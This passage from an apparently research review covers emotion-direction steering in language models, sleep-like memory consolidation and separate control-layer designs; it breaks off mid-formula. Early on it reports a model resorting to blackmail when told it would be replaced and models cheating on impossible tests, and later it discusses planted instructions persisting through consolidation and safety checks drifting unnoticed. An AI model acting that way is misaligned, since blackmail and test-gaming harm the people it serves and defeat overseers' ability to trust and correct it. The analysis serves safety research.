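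Another test put an early version of the model in the role of an email assistant that learns it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge of replacing it is having an affair. The model tried blackmail 22 per cent of the time. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that steering the model towards desperation and away from calm raised the rate to 72 per cent, while steering it the opposite way lowered the rate to 0.

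These effects are large, but they don't isolate arousal. Desperation is unpleasant as well as intense, and calm is pleasant as well as quiet, so the cause could be valence, or something more specific than valence or arousal. *Breaking Bad* (2026) describes a direction that represents a task going badly. Steering along it moved cheating on impossible tasks from 39 to 97 per cent, over a range in which the model always recognised that the tests were impossible. The paper attributes the change to persistence, which it distinguishes from mere desperation.

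The blackmail result was also much weaker in the only replication covered here that tested it. In *Gemotions*, the model used blackmail in 86 per cent of runs without steering, 89 per cent with desperation added, 82 per cent with calm added and 91 per cent with calm subtracted. The high starting rate left little room for an increase, and with 100 runs per condition, even the largest gap, between 82 and 91 per cent, could be due to chance.

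Removing the emotion directions also tests how much a model depends on them. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) removed eight of them from two small Qwen models that were classifying tweets as positive or negative. Accuracy fell by 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than after random changes of matched size, so the models relied on these directions for that task only slightly more than on arbitrary ones.

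### No lasting mood

Arousal in a brain persists and affects how the cortex handles later input. Sofroniew and colleagues found no comparable state in Claude. The emotion vectors track whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, including a character's feelings when Claude is writing a story. In conversations where a suitable reply called for a different emotion from the user's, vector activity at the end of the user's message was almost unrelated to activity just before the reply (a correlation of 0.11). Activity just before the reply was also a much better predictor of the reply's emotional tone (0.87 against 0.59).

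The researchers found no evidence that the assistant keeps an emotional state in persistent activity. It can still behave consistently because, at every token, the model can use the earlier text and the activity it computed there. Deleting that text would also remove the state, whereas a frightened animal stays aroused for some time after the threat has gone.

Steering supplies the persistence that the model lacks. Sun, Yan and colleagues, for example, added the same vector at every token. In such an experiment, the steering program is the control layer, as the brainstem is in an animal. But the resulting state is artificial and may not resemble anything that happens when the model runs without steering.

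Training can also make a lasting change. According to Anthropic, the model acquired its emotion vectors when it learned to predict text, and later training made "gloomy" and "reflective" more active and high-intensity emotions such as "enthusiastic" and "exasperated" less active. This looks like a lower resting level of arousal, but it is part of the weights, so nobody can adjust it for each task.

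Goldenberg and Gross, who study emotion in people, make the stronger claim that Claude's vectors only alter what the model produces and do nothing comparable to fear, which narrows a person's attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act. They argue this because each pass through the network has a fixed structure. The structure is fixed, but their conclusion doesn't follow from it. The words that a model attends to depend on its activity, so a steering vector could narrow its attention, and a thinking model can reason for longer or shorter before it answers. They infer that such effects are absent without measuring them.

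### An inverted U in Qwen3-8B

In *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether emotion affects reasoning itself. They built a system called E-STEER and used it mainly on Qwen3-8B. Its three settings are valence, arousal and dominance (the sense of being in control), and each runs from −10 to +10, with 0 as neutral.

To find the three directions, they gave the model the same task with contrasting emotional labels and recorded which units of a sparse autoencoder changed most. They then added the matching directions to the activity at one layer, without changing the prompt, while the model worked on logic, programming and maths problems.

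The success rate followed an inverted U along all three axes. For arousal, the best setting was +3, where the model did 4.7 per cent better than at neutral. The gains are relative, so a model that solved 60 problems out of 100 at neutral would solve about 63. The curve resembles the one relating locus coeruleus activity to task performance in monkeys.

In the same passage, the paper concludes that higher arousal "consistently yields better performance across all difficulty levels". That can't be literally true if performance falls again above +3. This may mean that the best setting was somewhat above neutral at every level of difficulty. An engineer who took the sentence literally and set arousal to +10 would make the model perform worse, going by the inverted U.

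An inverted U could also appear whatever the direction represents, because pushing a network's activity far enough in almost any direction takes it outside the range it learned to work in, and accuracy should then fall on both sides of neutral. Sun, Li and colleagues partly address this with a control on the logic problems, where performance varied 71 per cent less when they replaced the chosen units with random ones. The emotion units therefore affect performance more than random ones do, but possibly only because they disrupt the network more.

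The psychological reading requires the peak to lie away from zero, and the evidence for that is a small gain over neutral at the best of several settings. If neutral is one of those settings, the best can't score below it, so chance alone would tend to produce some gain.

The best arousal setting also changed with the task. When the model worked as an agent on longer tasks, its plans were most often valid at an arousal setting of −3, but only 0.3 per cent more often than at neutral. Its overall success peaked at +3, 16.7 per cent above neutral. Dominance had a larger effect on overall success, at 28 per cent. In story writing, creativity improved most with a mildly positive valence. These results do not suggest that arousal moves the model between proof and idea search.

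Results from one model with 8 billion weights can show that emotion-related directions sometimes affect whether a model solves a logic problem, but not that +3 is a good setting for any other model or that the inverted U is a general law. Sun, Yan and colleagues needed steering about seven times as strong to shift the Qwen3 models' behaviour as much as Llama's. At low strengths, Llama's maths accuracy stayed within 1 per cent of its usual level, so they saw no comparable benefit. *Under Pressure* (2026) found that steering along a direction between pressure and calm had opposite effects in a model with 0.8 billion weights and one with 2 billion. Sun, Li and colleagues also concede that their three axes are not strictly independent, so changing arousal may also change valence or dominance somewhat.

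### Anger at the card table

If arousal controlled exploration in language models, an angry or anxious model should explore differently from a neutral one. Ho, Zhu and colleagues tested this in *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (July 2026) using the Iowa Gambling Task, in which the player makes 100 choices from four decks of cards. Two decks pay $100 per choice but lose money in the long run because of large penalties, while the other two pay $50 and make a profit. Before the game, each model wrote a short scene to evoke a given emotion, and the scene stayed in its context.

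Emotion had no significant effect on average, whereas in people mood changes how quickly they learn the task. Anger, which the models rated as high in arousal, had effects in some combinations of model and agent design, but the direction varied. In the simplest design, anger made Qwen2.5-7B settle on one deck about 11 rounds earlier than in the neutral condition, but made GPT-oss-20b try more decks and settle later. Neither change reliably led to better or worse choices afterwards.

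This is weak evidence against an arousal control, because the emotion came from a text at the start of the game. If emotion vectors track only what is relevant at the moment, that text may have had little influence by the fiftieth card.

The method of inducing an emotion matters. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts with steering vectors, mainly in the small model Qwen3-4B, by offering it choices between a sure sum and a gamble. A prompt describing fear made the model refuse nearly every gamble, however good the odds. A fear vector also made it more cautious, but it still became more willing to gamble as the expected payoff rose, which is closer to how frightened people behave. The vector's effects were smaller and less reliable than the prompt's.

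With the prompt, the model wrote calm reasoning about how a frightened person would choose, whereas the vector gave the reasoning itself a frightened tone. This is some of the better evidence that a vector can alter how a model thinks, although the tone could also be just a change in vocabulary.

### Changing the words or changing the thinking

Sun, Yan and colleagues suspect that vocabulary explains much of the effect. They call their account lexical mediation. At its last step, a language model compares its activity with a stored vector u for each word, and the closer the match, the higher the word's score. Adding a steering vector v with strength a at that point changes the score by

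a × (v · u)

where v · u measures how far the two vectors point the same way. Steering therefore raises the scores of words whose vectors lean towards high arousal and lowers the scores of words that lean away from it.

Suppose a model is equally likely to begin its answer in two ways, and steering raises the score of one opening by 1 and lowers the other by 1. The first opening is then e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the second, so their probabilities are 88 and 12 per cent. Since the rest of an answer usually follows from how it begins, a small change to one word's score can change the whole answer.

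To test the account, the team picked 21 words, each typical of one kind of answer and rare in another. The two groups of words lay in different parts of the valence-arousal plane, and steering along the arousal axis steadily shifted the odds between them. Holding these words' scores fixed changed the model's answers drastically, whereas doing the same for 21 random words changed nothing. This is good evidence that a few words can determine what kind of answer the model gives, but weaker evidence that steering works only through them, because steering still had an effect when their scores were fixed. The team doesn't claim that this is the only mechanism.

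If lexical mediation explains most of the effect, arousal in a language model is a poor candidate for a mode of thought, because a mode should change how the system handles any problem. Changing the probability of certain words affects the reasoning only where those words matter, and the effect depends on which words lie near the arousal axis.

The distinction is less sharp in a thinking model because the model reasons by writing. Steering that made words such as "however" more likely at decision points in an argument could make the model check its work more often, which would count as a change of mode. Steering can also work less directly, as with Ward and colleagues' backtracking vector, which had almost no direct effect on the score for "wait". Measuring the direct effect of E-STEER's arousal direction on word scores would help show whether its gains in logic come from making a few words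 more likely or from a deeper change.

### Side effects on conduct

Arousal steering also changes how often models refuse requests and how often they flatter users by agreeing with their opinions. A control meant only to improve a model's proofs can therefore change its safety behaviour too. Tests of reasoning could easily miss this, because Llama's maths scores moved little at low steering strengths. In E-STEER, the best arousal setting for logic and maths also differed from the one that produced the fewest unsafe outputs.

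Strong steering also has side effects. In *Breaking Bad*, pushing hard against the "going badly" direction, as one might to prevent cheating, cut accuracy on school maths problems by 5.8 percentage points. It also stopped the model from detecting its own failures. Scores for following instructions stayed stable, so a tester who checked only those would have missed both problems.

Reading the model's reasoning may not reveal the change either. Anthropic found that increasing the "desperate" vector raised cheating as much as reducing "calm" did. Reducing "calm" also produced obvious outbursts in capital letters, but when "desperate" was increased, the reasoning sometimes looked composed and methodical. The company suggests monitoring the vectors so that a spike in desperation or panic triggers a closer look at the output.

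## Sleep phases that move memory into weights

Ordinary use doesn't change a language model's weights, so when the context ends, the model loses any correction a user made or lemma it found. Consolidation, the third mode, would let the model keep some of this. The obvious method is to keep training the model on its recent experience, but a network trained this way tends to lose what it knew before.

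### Catastrophic forgetting

Researchers call this loss catastrophic forgetting, and two weights are enough to produce it. Suppose a tiny network computes

output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

A network that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ with both weights at 1 correctly answers 2 for the input (1, 1). Training it only to answer 0 for the input (1, 0) lowers w₁ to 0 and leaves w₂ alone, because only w₁ affects that answer. The network gets the new example right, but its answer for (1, 1) drops from 2 to 1. Setting w₁ to 0 and w₂ to 2 would fit both examples, and training finds these weights if it alternates between the two.

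A lower learning rate doesn't help much, because w₁ still reaches 0, only later. Alternating between old and new examples does help, which is why McClelland and colleagues' network could learn about penguins without damage to its earlier learning when it kept training on other animals. Engineers can also hold the most important old weights near their present values, or freeze the old weights and add new ones. Replay needs the old examples or a good substitute, protecting weights leaves less room for new learning, and adding weights makes the network grow.

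### Early systems with a sleep phase

Geoffrey Hinton, Peter Dayan and two colleagues published the wake-sleep algorithm in 1995. Their network has one set of connections that infers hidden causes from data and another that generates data from causes. In the wake phase, the network receives real data, infers causes, and trains the generating connections to reproduce the data from them. In the sleep phase, it picks causes itself, generates data from them, and trains the inferring connections to recover those causes, which are already known.

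During the sleep phase, the network trains its inference connections on data it generates itself. Early in training, this data looks nothing like real data, so the connections learn to solve the wrong problems. The sleep phase also doesn't move anything out of a short-term store, so it resembles consolidation less than its name suggests.

DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues published in 2021, comes closer to switching between modes. While awake, it solves problems by searching for small programs that work, guided by a network that predicts which commands will be useful. In one sleep phase, it finds pieces of code that recur in its solutions and adds them to its library as new commands. In another, it trains the network, partly on problems it has solved and partly on dreamed ones. It creates a dreamed problem by building a random program from the library and running it. The network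 is then trained to identify the program from its output.

Compressing the solutions makes later searches much shorter. With ten commands, there are 100 million programs of eight steps. If the solution repeats the same four steps twice, and the library has gained a command for those four, the solution is only two steps long and is one of 121 programs of that length. DreamCoder searches, consolidates and practises in turn, but it runs a different procedure for each, and no global setting turns one procedure into another.

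Tadros, Krishnan and colleagues (2022) used a method closer to biology in *Sleep-like unsupervised replay reduces catastrophic forgetting in artificial neural networks*. They trained small networks on one group of images after another. Between groups, they switched the units to a spiking mode, fed in noise with the average brightness of past images, and let a local rule adjust connections according to which units fired together. This restored part of the accuracy the networks had lost on earlier groups, without showing them stored images. Some of the old knowledge must have survived in the weights, even though the networks could no longer use it.

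### Sleeping when the context is full

Lee, McLeish and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Need Sleep?*, apply a sleep phase to the context of a language model. (This is a different team from the Lee and colleagues who built the Doya-DaYu agent.) An ordinary model stores a key and a value for every token and looks them up through attention, so its memory use grows with the text. Many newer models combine attention with layers that hold a table of fast weights, S, whose size is fixed. In a simple version, each token changes the table like this:

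S ← f·S + w·v·kᵀ

Here k and v are the token's key and value, f is the fraction of the old content that survives, and w is how strongly the layer writes new content. Multiplying S by k later returns a weakened v. If k has length 1, w = 0.5 and f = 0.9, the layer returns half of v immediately and 17 per cent of it ten unrelated tokens later. The ordinary weights compute f and w for each token, so the core sets the learning rate of its own short-term store.

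A table like this can hold a fact, but a single pass may not be enough to draw a conclusion from it. Lee and colleagues show this with Rule 110, which repeatedly rewrites a row of 0s and 1s. A cell becomes 1 if it or its right-hand neighbour is 1, unless it and both neighbours are 1. With 0s beyond the ends, 001110 becomes 011010. No general shortcut is known for predicting the row many steps ahead.

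The model reads four unrelated strings of 24 digits and loses its attention cache after each one. It then has to give the first digit that each string would have after t steps of the rule, using one pass per answer. Raising t lengthens the calculation without adding anything to remember, and a standard four-layer model quickly gets worse as t rises.

With sleep, the model starts with its fast weights at zero and reads the first string. It passes the string through all four layers, which write to the fast weights, and feeds the result back into the first layer until it has made N passes. It then discards the cache and intermediate results, keeping only the fast weights. It repeats this for the other three strings, then gives its answers. Training scores only those answers and adjusts the ordinary weights so that what they write during sleep is useful later.

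At t = 32, the model with a single pass got about 10 per cent of cases exactly right after nearly five billion training tokens. Two passes gave about 20 per cent, and three or four gave over 30 per cent. If "exactly right" means all four digits, guessing would score 6 per cent, and a score of 30 per cent would mean getting each digit right about 74 per cent of the time. So sleep clearly helped, but the model was still far from mastering the rule.

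In a second task, the model received a shuffled list of up to 75 links forming a loop. Only after its sleep phase was it asked which node lies a given number of links after another. With one pass, the model made little progress on questions of four links or more, and with two it stalled at eight. Only the model with four passes began to improve at sixteen.

Lee and colleagues adapted two existing models for the mathematics test, GSM-Infinite. Its problems contain 2,000 to 3,300 tokens, including distracting material, and the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The table shows the percentage accuracy of Ouro, a model with 1.4 billion weights, averaged over three training runs.

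| Passes | 2 operations | 4 operations | 6 operations | 8 operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 68 | 77 | 28 | 12 |
| 2 | 84 | 89 | 41 | 17 |
| 4 | 84 | 92 | 53 | 23 |

The third and fourth passes did not improve accuracy on the easiest problems but raised it by twelve points on those with six operations. The figures for one pass are rough, with a standard error of 15 points on the easiest problems. The second model, Jet-Nemotron, gained less. Six passes raised its accuracy from 74 to 81 per cent on six-operation problems and from 35 to 39 per cent on eight-operation ones.

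The models in these comparisons trained on the same text but used different amounts of computation. Training slows roughly in proportion to N, so a deeper network trained with the same amount of computation might achieve some of the same gain. Each model also trained with its own number of passes, so the results don't show that someone could make a finished model sleep longer on a hard problem, as a usable control would allow.

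This sleep turns a full context into a compact working memory, but the fast weights reset to zero with each new text, so the model carries nothing it learned from one text into the next.

### Layers that learn at different speeds

Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, want memories to last. They replace each fixed store of knowledge in the network with a chain of blocks that update at different intervals. Block number ℓ follows this rule:

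θₗ ← θₗ − Σ ηₗ·g(θₗ, xₜ) at every Cₗ-th step; otherwise θₗ stays the same

θₗ stands for the block's weights, ηₗ for its learning rate, and g for the correction that input xₜ calls for. The sum covers the inputs since the last update. If C is 1,000 for the fastest block and 10,000 for the slowest, the fastest changes ten times for each change in the slowest. The design thus has two plasticity settings per block, one for how far it moves and one for how often.

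Each update to a fast block can overwrite stored memory, so the model sleeps just before the update. It first calculates the block's new weights without applying them. It then trains a second version of itself, the student, to behave like the current model, the teacher. The student has the fast block's new weights and a small set of newly unlocked weights in the next, slower block, and training changes only the unlocked weights. Once the student behaves like the teacher, the model applies the fast block's update and clears the extra weights that block gained in earlier sleeps.

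The unlocked weights store what the fast block is about to lose. All the older weights stay frozen, so this step can't overwrite them. The additions are small. In a layer 4,000 numbers wide, a low-rank unit with an inner width of 64 has 512,000 weights, compared with 16 million in a full matrix. Programmers can build in the spare weights from the start and keep them switched off until a sleep phase needs them. The slowest block has no slower block to transfer its memories to, so a model that ran long enough would presumably use up its spare weights.

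Training a student to reproduce a teacher is called distillation. The model has no outside data while it sleeps, so the teacher writes the practice text, and the student is also corrected on text it writes itself. Behrouz and colleagues found that this gave the student the knowledge but not the habit of using it. They therefore rewarded the student for continuing the teacher's texts with meaning and wording close to the teacher's own continuations. For example, a ten-token continuation that needs two edits to match the original scores 0.8 for wording.

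In one test of this stage, a model learned to translate from Manchu and Kalamang, two languages absent from its training data. When it learned them one after the other from its context alone, its performance fell almost to its starting level. With three levels of consolidation, it did nearly as well as when it learned each language separately. Consolidation also gave the best results when the model learned new categories of text in sequence. Updating the slowest block more often reduced performance on long documents, so some part of the system needs to stay nearly fixed.

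The gains in mathematics are smaller. On three sets of competition problems, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 79.2, 69.0 and 46.1 per cent after consolidation, compared with 76.4, 68.1 and 44.9 after ordinary reinforcement learning. Without the unlocked weights, each score fell by about one point. One point on a 30-problem competition is about a third of a problem, so this drop is weak evidence that reasoning benefits from the extra capacity.

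### What dreaming adds

In the second stage, the model writes texts to train itself on. Behrouz and colleagues built this stage on SEAL, a method Zweiger and colleagues introduced in 2025. The model receives a passage and writes several "dreams" about it, such as restatements or implications. While it writes, the network switches on a randomly chosen unit it would not normally use, to bring in unrelated knowledge. A filter keeps the dreams likely to have the largest effect on the weights, plus a few random ones for variety. The system trains a separate copy of the model on each dream and tests it. If the copy does better than before, the model gets a reward for writing that dream.

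The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly, without access to the text, after the model had learned either one passage or 200.

| Method | One passage | 200 passages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No training on the passages | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 33.4 | 32.0 |
| Consolidation without dreaming | 35.7 | 36.2 |
| SEAL | 46.7 | 43.2 |
| Consolidation and dreaming | 48.9 | 46.2 |

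Most of the improvement comes from dreaming. Removing it lowers the score by 13 points for one passage and 10 for 200. No experiment exactly tests dreaming without consolidation. The closest comparison is SEAL, which lacks consolidation but also chooses its training texts differently, and the full system scores only two or three points higher. Consolidation seems to matter a little more with many passages, as expected of a method for preventing interference. The randomly chosen units, the part most like the popular idea of a dream, add 0.9 points for one passage and 1.5 for 200.

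The full system also scored 80 per cent on a set of eight visual puzzles, compared with 72.5 per cent for SEAL. Each puzzle had five dreams, and the score was the share of dreams that led to a right answer, so the difference is three dreams out of forty.

Dreaming works here because there are questions with known answers to test whether a dream helped. A system usually has no such questions after a conversation about a user's plans or a failed attempt at an open problem.

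### Rewriting the notes instead

Most systems with a sleep phase rewrite text without changing the weights. *Sleep-time Compute* (Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that uses idle time to study a stored context, predict the user's questions, and compute quantities needed to answer them. This work produces additional context for the model to use when the questions arrive.

*Auto-Dreamer* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to tidy another agent's notes. After each task, a simple writer module adds notes to a bank, each with a link to the record it came from. Every eight to ten tasks, the trained model takes the new notes and any older ones the agent has recently used, and writes a replacement set. Whatever it doesn't write again disappears from the active bank.

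The consolidator was rewarded for how well the agent performed with the new notes and for how much performance fell when some of them were hidden at random. If the agent succeeds 60 per cent of the time with all the notes and 50 per cent with some hidden, the consolidator gets a bonus proportional to that ten-point drop. It gets no bonus for duplicates, because hiding one changes little, and harmful notes lower its reward.

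In simulated science experiments, the agent succeeded 41 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the best rival and 29 per cent with no memory, and its notes took up a twelfth of the rival's space. It also did best in two settings the consolidator had never trained on, though in web browsing it led by only 0.3 points. An untrained consolidator made the bank about as compact, but the science score was only 31 per cent, so the notes are short because everything is rewritten, but it is training that makes them useful.

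Ye and colleagues give examples of consolidation both helping and hurting an agent. One original memory bank listed both the crocodile and the sea turtle as the longest-lived animal, and its garbled note about elephants led the agent to repeat an invalid command 16 times. The consolidator replaced these notes with advice to compare the available animals, and the agent succeeded. But in a household task, it turned notes on where to find an alarm clock and a lamp into general advice about examining objects, and the agent then searched the wrong desk.

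Companies now sell similar features. Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a job that reads an agent's stored notes and up to 100 past sessions, then writes a new store, merging duplicates and replacing outdated entries. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that completion rates rose about sixfold in tests by Harvey, a legal software company, but doesn't give the rates.

A background process in ChatGPT compiles information about the user from many conversations. OpenAI's *Dreaming* gives the example of a memory that someone is going to Singapore in July, which the process changes to the past tense after the trip. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes the result as a prose profile sorted into areas such as work and travel. Neither source describes any change to the model's weights.

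### Which systems change plasticity

Only one of these recent designs alters plasticity during sleep.

| System | What sleep rewrites | Trained weights | Plasticity during sleep |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lee and colleagues | Fast weights for the current text | Fixed | Same as when awake |
| Behrouz and colleagues | Newly unlocked weights, then the fast block | Changed | Old weights frozen, new ones opened |
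| Sleep-time compute | Text prepared for later questions | Fixed | None |
| Auto-Dreamer | The agent's notes | Fixed | None |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's dreaming | Stored notes or a user profile | No change described | None described |

In Lee and colleagues' model, the fast weights change both during sleep and while the model is answering. Sleep gives them more passes over the same material, with no special learning rate. In the design by Behrouz and colleagues, sleep determines which weights can change. Neither needs a higher learning rate for consolidation, as in the two-store account of the brain. Both systems sleep on a schedule, and the important difference between waking and sleep is what the system processes and where it can store the result.

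Some parts of the sleep analogy are useful in these designs. With no new input, a model can spend time on old material without keeping anyone waiting, and it can use a fixed copy of itself as the teacher. The split between a fast store and a slow one also matters, and clearing the fast store afterwards makes room for new material.

The other similarities to sleep are mostly in name. Behrouz and colleagues match consolidation to slow-wave sleep and self-training to REM sleep, but their results would be the same if the stages were called compression and practice. Lee and colleagues' model goes over only the text in front of it, so it lacks the mixing of new memories with old that makes replay useful against forgetting. None of these systems has a global signal that works like acetylcholine. In *ZenBrain*, Bering (2026) lists sleep consolidation among the algorithms of a memory system but notes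 that the version he has released doesn't replay anything.

### Mistakes that outlast the conversation

Forgetting everything between conversations is a useful safety property. If a user convinces a model of something false, or the model reads a hidden instruction on a web page, the effect normally ends with the context. Consolidation removes that limit. Distillation doesn't separate good memories from bad, because it trains the student to match the teacher whether or not the teacher is right, so a method that works better also preserves a planted instruction more faithfully.

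Written notes carry the same risk, though people can read them. The agent that repeated an invalid command 16 times was following an accidental error in its memory, and it would probably have trusted a malicious note just as much. Consolidation might remove such a note, as it removed the contradictory ones about animals, or it might turn a single bad instruction into a general rule. Auto-Dreamer's new notes most often draw on five older ones, so a planted claim could be blended with four true ones. The links back to the original records would help an investigator trace it.

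Training can shift a model's values and habits even when the training text contains no false statements. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second copy of the same base model, trained on those numbers, developed a stronger preference for owls. The effect largely disappeared when the base models differed. In self-distillation, teacher and student always share a base model, so filtering the dreams for bad content would not be enough to stop a trait from passing between them.

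There is also evidence that self-distillation itself can damage a model. Behrouz and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis by Kim and colleagues of models that learned mathematics from a version of themselves with access to extra information, such as a worked solution. The student models expressed less uncertainty as they reasoned. They improved quickly on problems like those in training, but their performance on other kinds fell by up to 40 per cent. The teacher expresses little uncertainty because it has the extra information, and the student learns to copy that confidence without having the information. Other teams cited in the same review found that repeating self-distillation many times could make training collapse.

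Behrouz and colleagues argue that their order of stages reduces this danger because the model stores new knowledge in separate weights before dreaming changes anything else. Their results on forgetting offer limited support, since the benchmarks measure what the model remembers and how many problems it solves, but not whether it still refuses harmful requests or admits when it is unsure.

### Checking an update before keeping it

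The design already has a natural place for a safety check. The model calculates the fast block's new weights, then trains the unlocked ones, before putting both into use. Before that last step, a tester could run the student through a fixed set of safety tests and discard the update if the student failed. The published system uses this pause only for distillation. The system also tests dreams, rewarding one only if a copy of the model trained on it improves. But that test measures task performance, so a dream that made the model more accurate and less honest would still earn the reward.

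Another kind of check tests the training material. *GATES* (2026), as Behrouz and colleagues describe it, has the teacher answer several times and lets the student learn only to the extent that the answers agree. This should remove many random errors, but not a planted belief that makes the teacher give the same wrong answer every time.

A developer can check notes just by reading them. By default, Anthropic's dreaming job writes to a new store and leaves the old one untouched, so a developer can compare the two and discard the result. A later option writes the result into the existing store instead, which is convenient but overwrites the version a developer would want to go back to. Anthropic also lets developers apply updates automatically, which is convenient but skips the review. OpenAI lets users review and correct a summary of what ChatGPT has remembered. Because the summary leaves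 things out, users are more likely to spot a wrong home town in it than a subtle instruction.

Nobody can read half a million new weights in this way. Switching off the newest unit wouldn't fully undo a sleep, because the fast block has changed too and later learning may depend on both. The reliable way to undo it is to restore a saved copy, as with AlphaProof's training during a contest, but that also discards everything useful the model has learned since the copy was saved.

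Tests after each sleep also need a fixed baseline. Suppose a model passes whenever it refuses harmful requests at least 99 per cent as often as it did the night before. After 100 nights, it could be refusing only 37 per cent as often as it did at the start without ever failing a test. Comparing each new version with the original would reveal the decline within a few nights.

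## Designs that build the control layer separately

Researchers built most of the systems described so far by adding a control to a finished core or by training the core until it absorbed the control. A few have started with the control layer instead. They have had to decide which signals it should read, which settings it should change, and whether it should ever learn.

### A steam engine under pressure

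The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner built his Psi theory around an agent that has to look after itself. In *Das Leben von Ψ*, Dörner, Schaub and Detje describe the agent as a simulated steam engine on an island with 45 places. It uses up water and oil, so it has to find more of both while avoiding places where falling rocks damage it. It also has needs for information. Its certainty falls when events don't match its predictions, and its competence falls when its actions fail. *PSI* (2013), a later account in English, builds the theory on five basic human needs.

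One need directs the agent at a time. The program multiplies the strength of each need by the estimated chance of satisfying it and picks the need with the highest score. A thirst of 0.8 with a 30 per cent chance of success scores 0.24, and a hunger of 0.5 with a 60 per cent chance scores 0.30, so the agent pursues food. It first searches its memory for a known route to food. If it finds none, it tries to plan a route from separate steps, and if planning fails, it uses trial and error.

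A few modulators change how all of these steps run. Activation, or arousal, rises with the number and strength of unmet needs and makes the agent more ready to act. This is closer to arousal in a brain than to the emotional intensity that researchers look for in language models. Each of the other modulators has drawbacks at both high and low settings.

| Modulator | What it sets | If too high | If too low |
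| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selection threshold | How hard it is for another need or event to interrupt the current goal | Rigid behaviour that misses sudden dangers and opportunities | Constant switching between goals |
| Resolution level | How exactly the agent compares situations in memory | Slow responses | False matches, short crude plans and risky actions |
| Securing rate | How often the agent stops to check its surroundings | Little time for anything but looking out for danger | Missed changes in the surroundings |

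High activation raises the selection threshold and lowers the resolution level. Dörner and his co-authors open their paper with an example of this effect. The agent is short of water and can't recall how to reach any. It tries one thing after another, hardly plans, and ends up under falling rocks at a place it had already learned to avoid. It still has this knowledge but doesn't use it under pressure. So one core can behave quite differently under different settings, as hypothesized, and a safety rule the core has learned may have no effect in some modes.

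Resolution is the most interesting of these modulators for a reasoning system. Suppose the agent describes each situation by ten yes-or-no features, and two unrelated situations agree on each feature half the time. If the agent requires all ten to match, about one unrelated situation in a thousand will look the same as the current one. If it requires at least seven, about 172 in a thousand will. Most of these resemblances are worthless, but the agent needs some of them when searching for ideas and must exclude them all from a proof. Dörner and his co-authors say that planning with incomplete memories misleads the agent and also produces its "creative" solutions.

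Changing the temperature doesn't alter the ranking of options, but lowering the resolution changes which options seem to apply. No language model in the work described here has a setting equivalent to resolution. Such a setting would also be risky, because an agent at low resolution may wrongly conclude that it has reached its goal or that the conditions for a dangerous action are met.

### Emotions as settings

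Bach, Bauer and Vuine explain that basic emotions in Psi theory emerge from configurations of parameters such as arousal, resolution level, and pleasure or distress signals, with no separate emotion module. In fright, for example, an unexpected event lowers certainty from 0.9 to 0.8, but the program first drops it to 0.7 and then lets it recover. The brief overshoot sharply raises activation, and the agent stops what it was doing and looks around. If certainty stays low, the agent tends to investigate when its competence is high and to flee when its competence is low.

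The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach turned the theory into a software architecture called MicroPsi. In a set of slides, Bach (2015) lists four modulators: arousal, resolution, selection threshold and securing rate. By 2019 there were six, and Bach, Coutinho and Lichtinger (2019), in *Extending MicroPsi's Model of Motivation and Emotion for Conversational Agents*, give a formula for each one's target. For arousal it is

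arousal = (urge + urgency) / limit − 1

Urge is the combined strength of all the agent's needs, and urgency measures how little time is left to satisfy them. With a limit of 1, an urge of 0.9 and an urgency of 0.7 give an arousal of 0.6, while 0.2 and 0.1 give −0.7. A modulator moves to its target at a set speed and later drifts back to a baseline, which gives the agent the lasting mood that Sofroniew and colleagues didn't find in Claude.

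In this version, a strong goal raises the resolution level and an urgent one lowers it. The agent therefore thinks most carefully when a goal is important but not urgent, which is roughly the situation of someone checking a proof.

Joy is then positive valence with high arousal, and bliss is positive valence with a high resolution level. A MicroPsi agent could therefore be in a joyful state without representing the idea of joy. Researchers studying language models instead start from emotion words and look for activity that matches them. Some emotions, such as shame and envy, require knowledge as well as settings, because shame depends on other agents thinking less of you and envy on a comparison with someone else's status.

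The evidence for this is thin. Psi theory has many adjustable numbers, and most of its predictions are qualitative. Bach, Coutinho and Lichtinger tested their version by labelling the events in videos of actors and displaying the emotions the model produced. They concede that this doesn't show whether the model is psychologically accurate. The test also didn't measure reasoning.

### System M

Psi's modulators adjust a core whose arrangement stays much the same. A more recent line of work lets the controller change the arrangement itself. Its forerunner is the "configurator" that Yann LeCun proposed when he was chief AI scientist at Meta. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes it as one of six modules. The others include modules for perception, for predicting how the world will change, and for proposing actions. The configurator prepares the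 other five for each task, possibly by changing their parameters. LeCun left open the problem of how to build and train it.

Four years later, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) proposed a fuller design in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*. They point out that engineers choose an AI model's data, order its training stages and switch it from one kind of learning to another, and that the model learns essentially nothing after release. They want a controller inside the system to take over the engineers' work, and they call it System M, for meta-control.

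System M manages two kinds of learning. System A learns from observation, by predicting the hidden or future parts of what it perceives. Six-month-old babies can tell monkey faces apart as well as human ones, but by nine months they have specialised in human faces by watching, without any reward. System A handles huge amounts of data well, but it can't select what to observe next and has trouble telling causes from correlations. System B learns from action, as babies do when they learn to walk by falling over. It can find solutions that nobody demonstrated but needs a very large number of attempts.

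The two systems can make up for each other's weaknesses. System A's predictions let System B plan instead of trying things blindly, and System B can turn the head or pick up an object so that System A gets more useful data. To imitate someone, a learner has to alternate between the two, watching a movement, trying it, and watching again.

System M decides when to switch. Its rule has the form

π(aᵐ | sᵐ)

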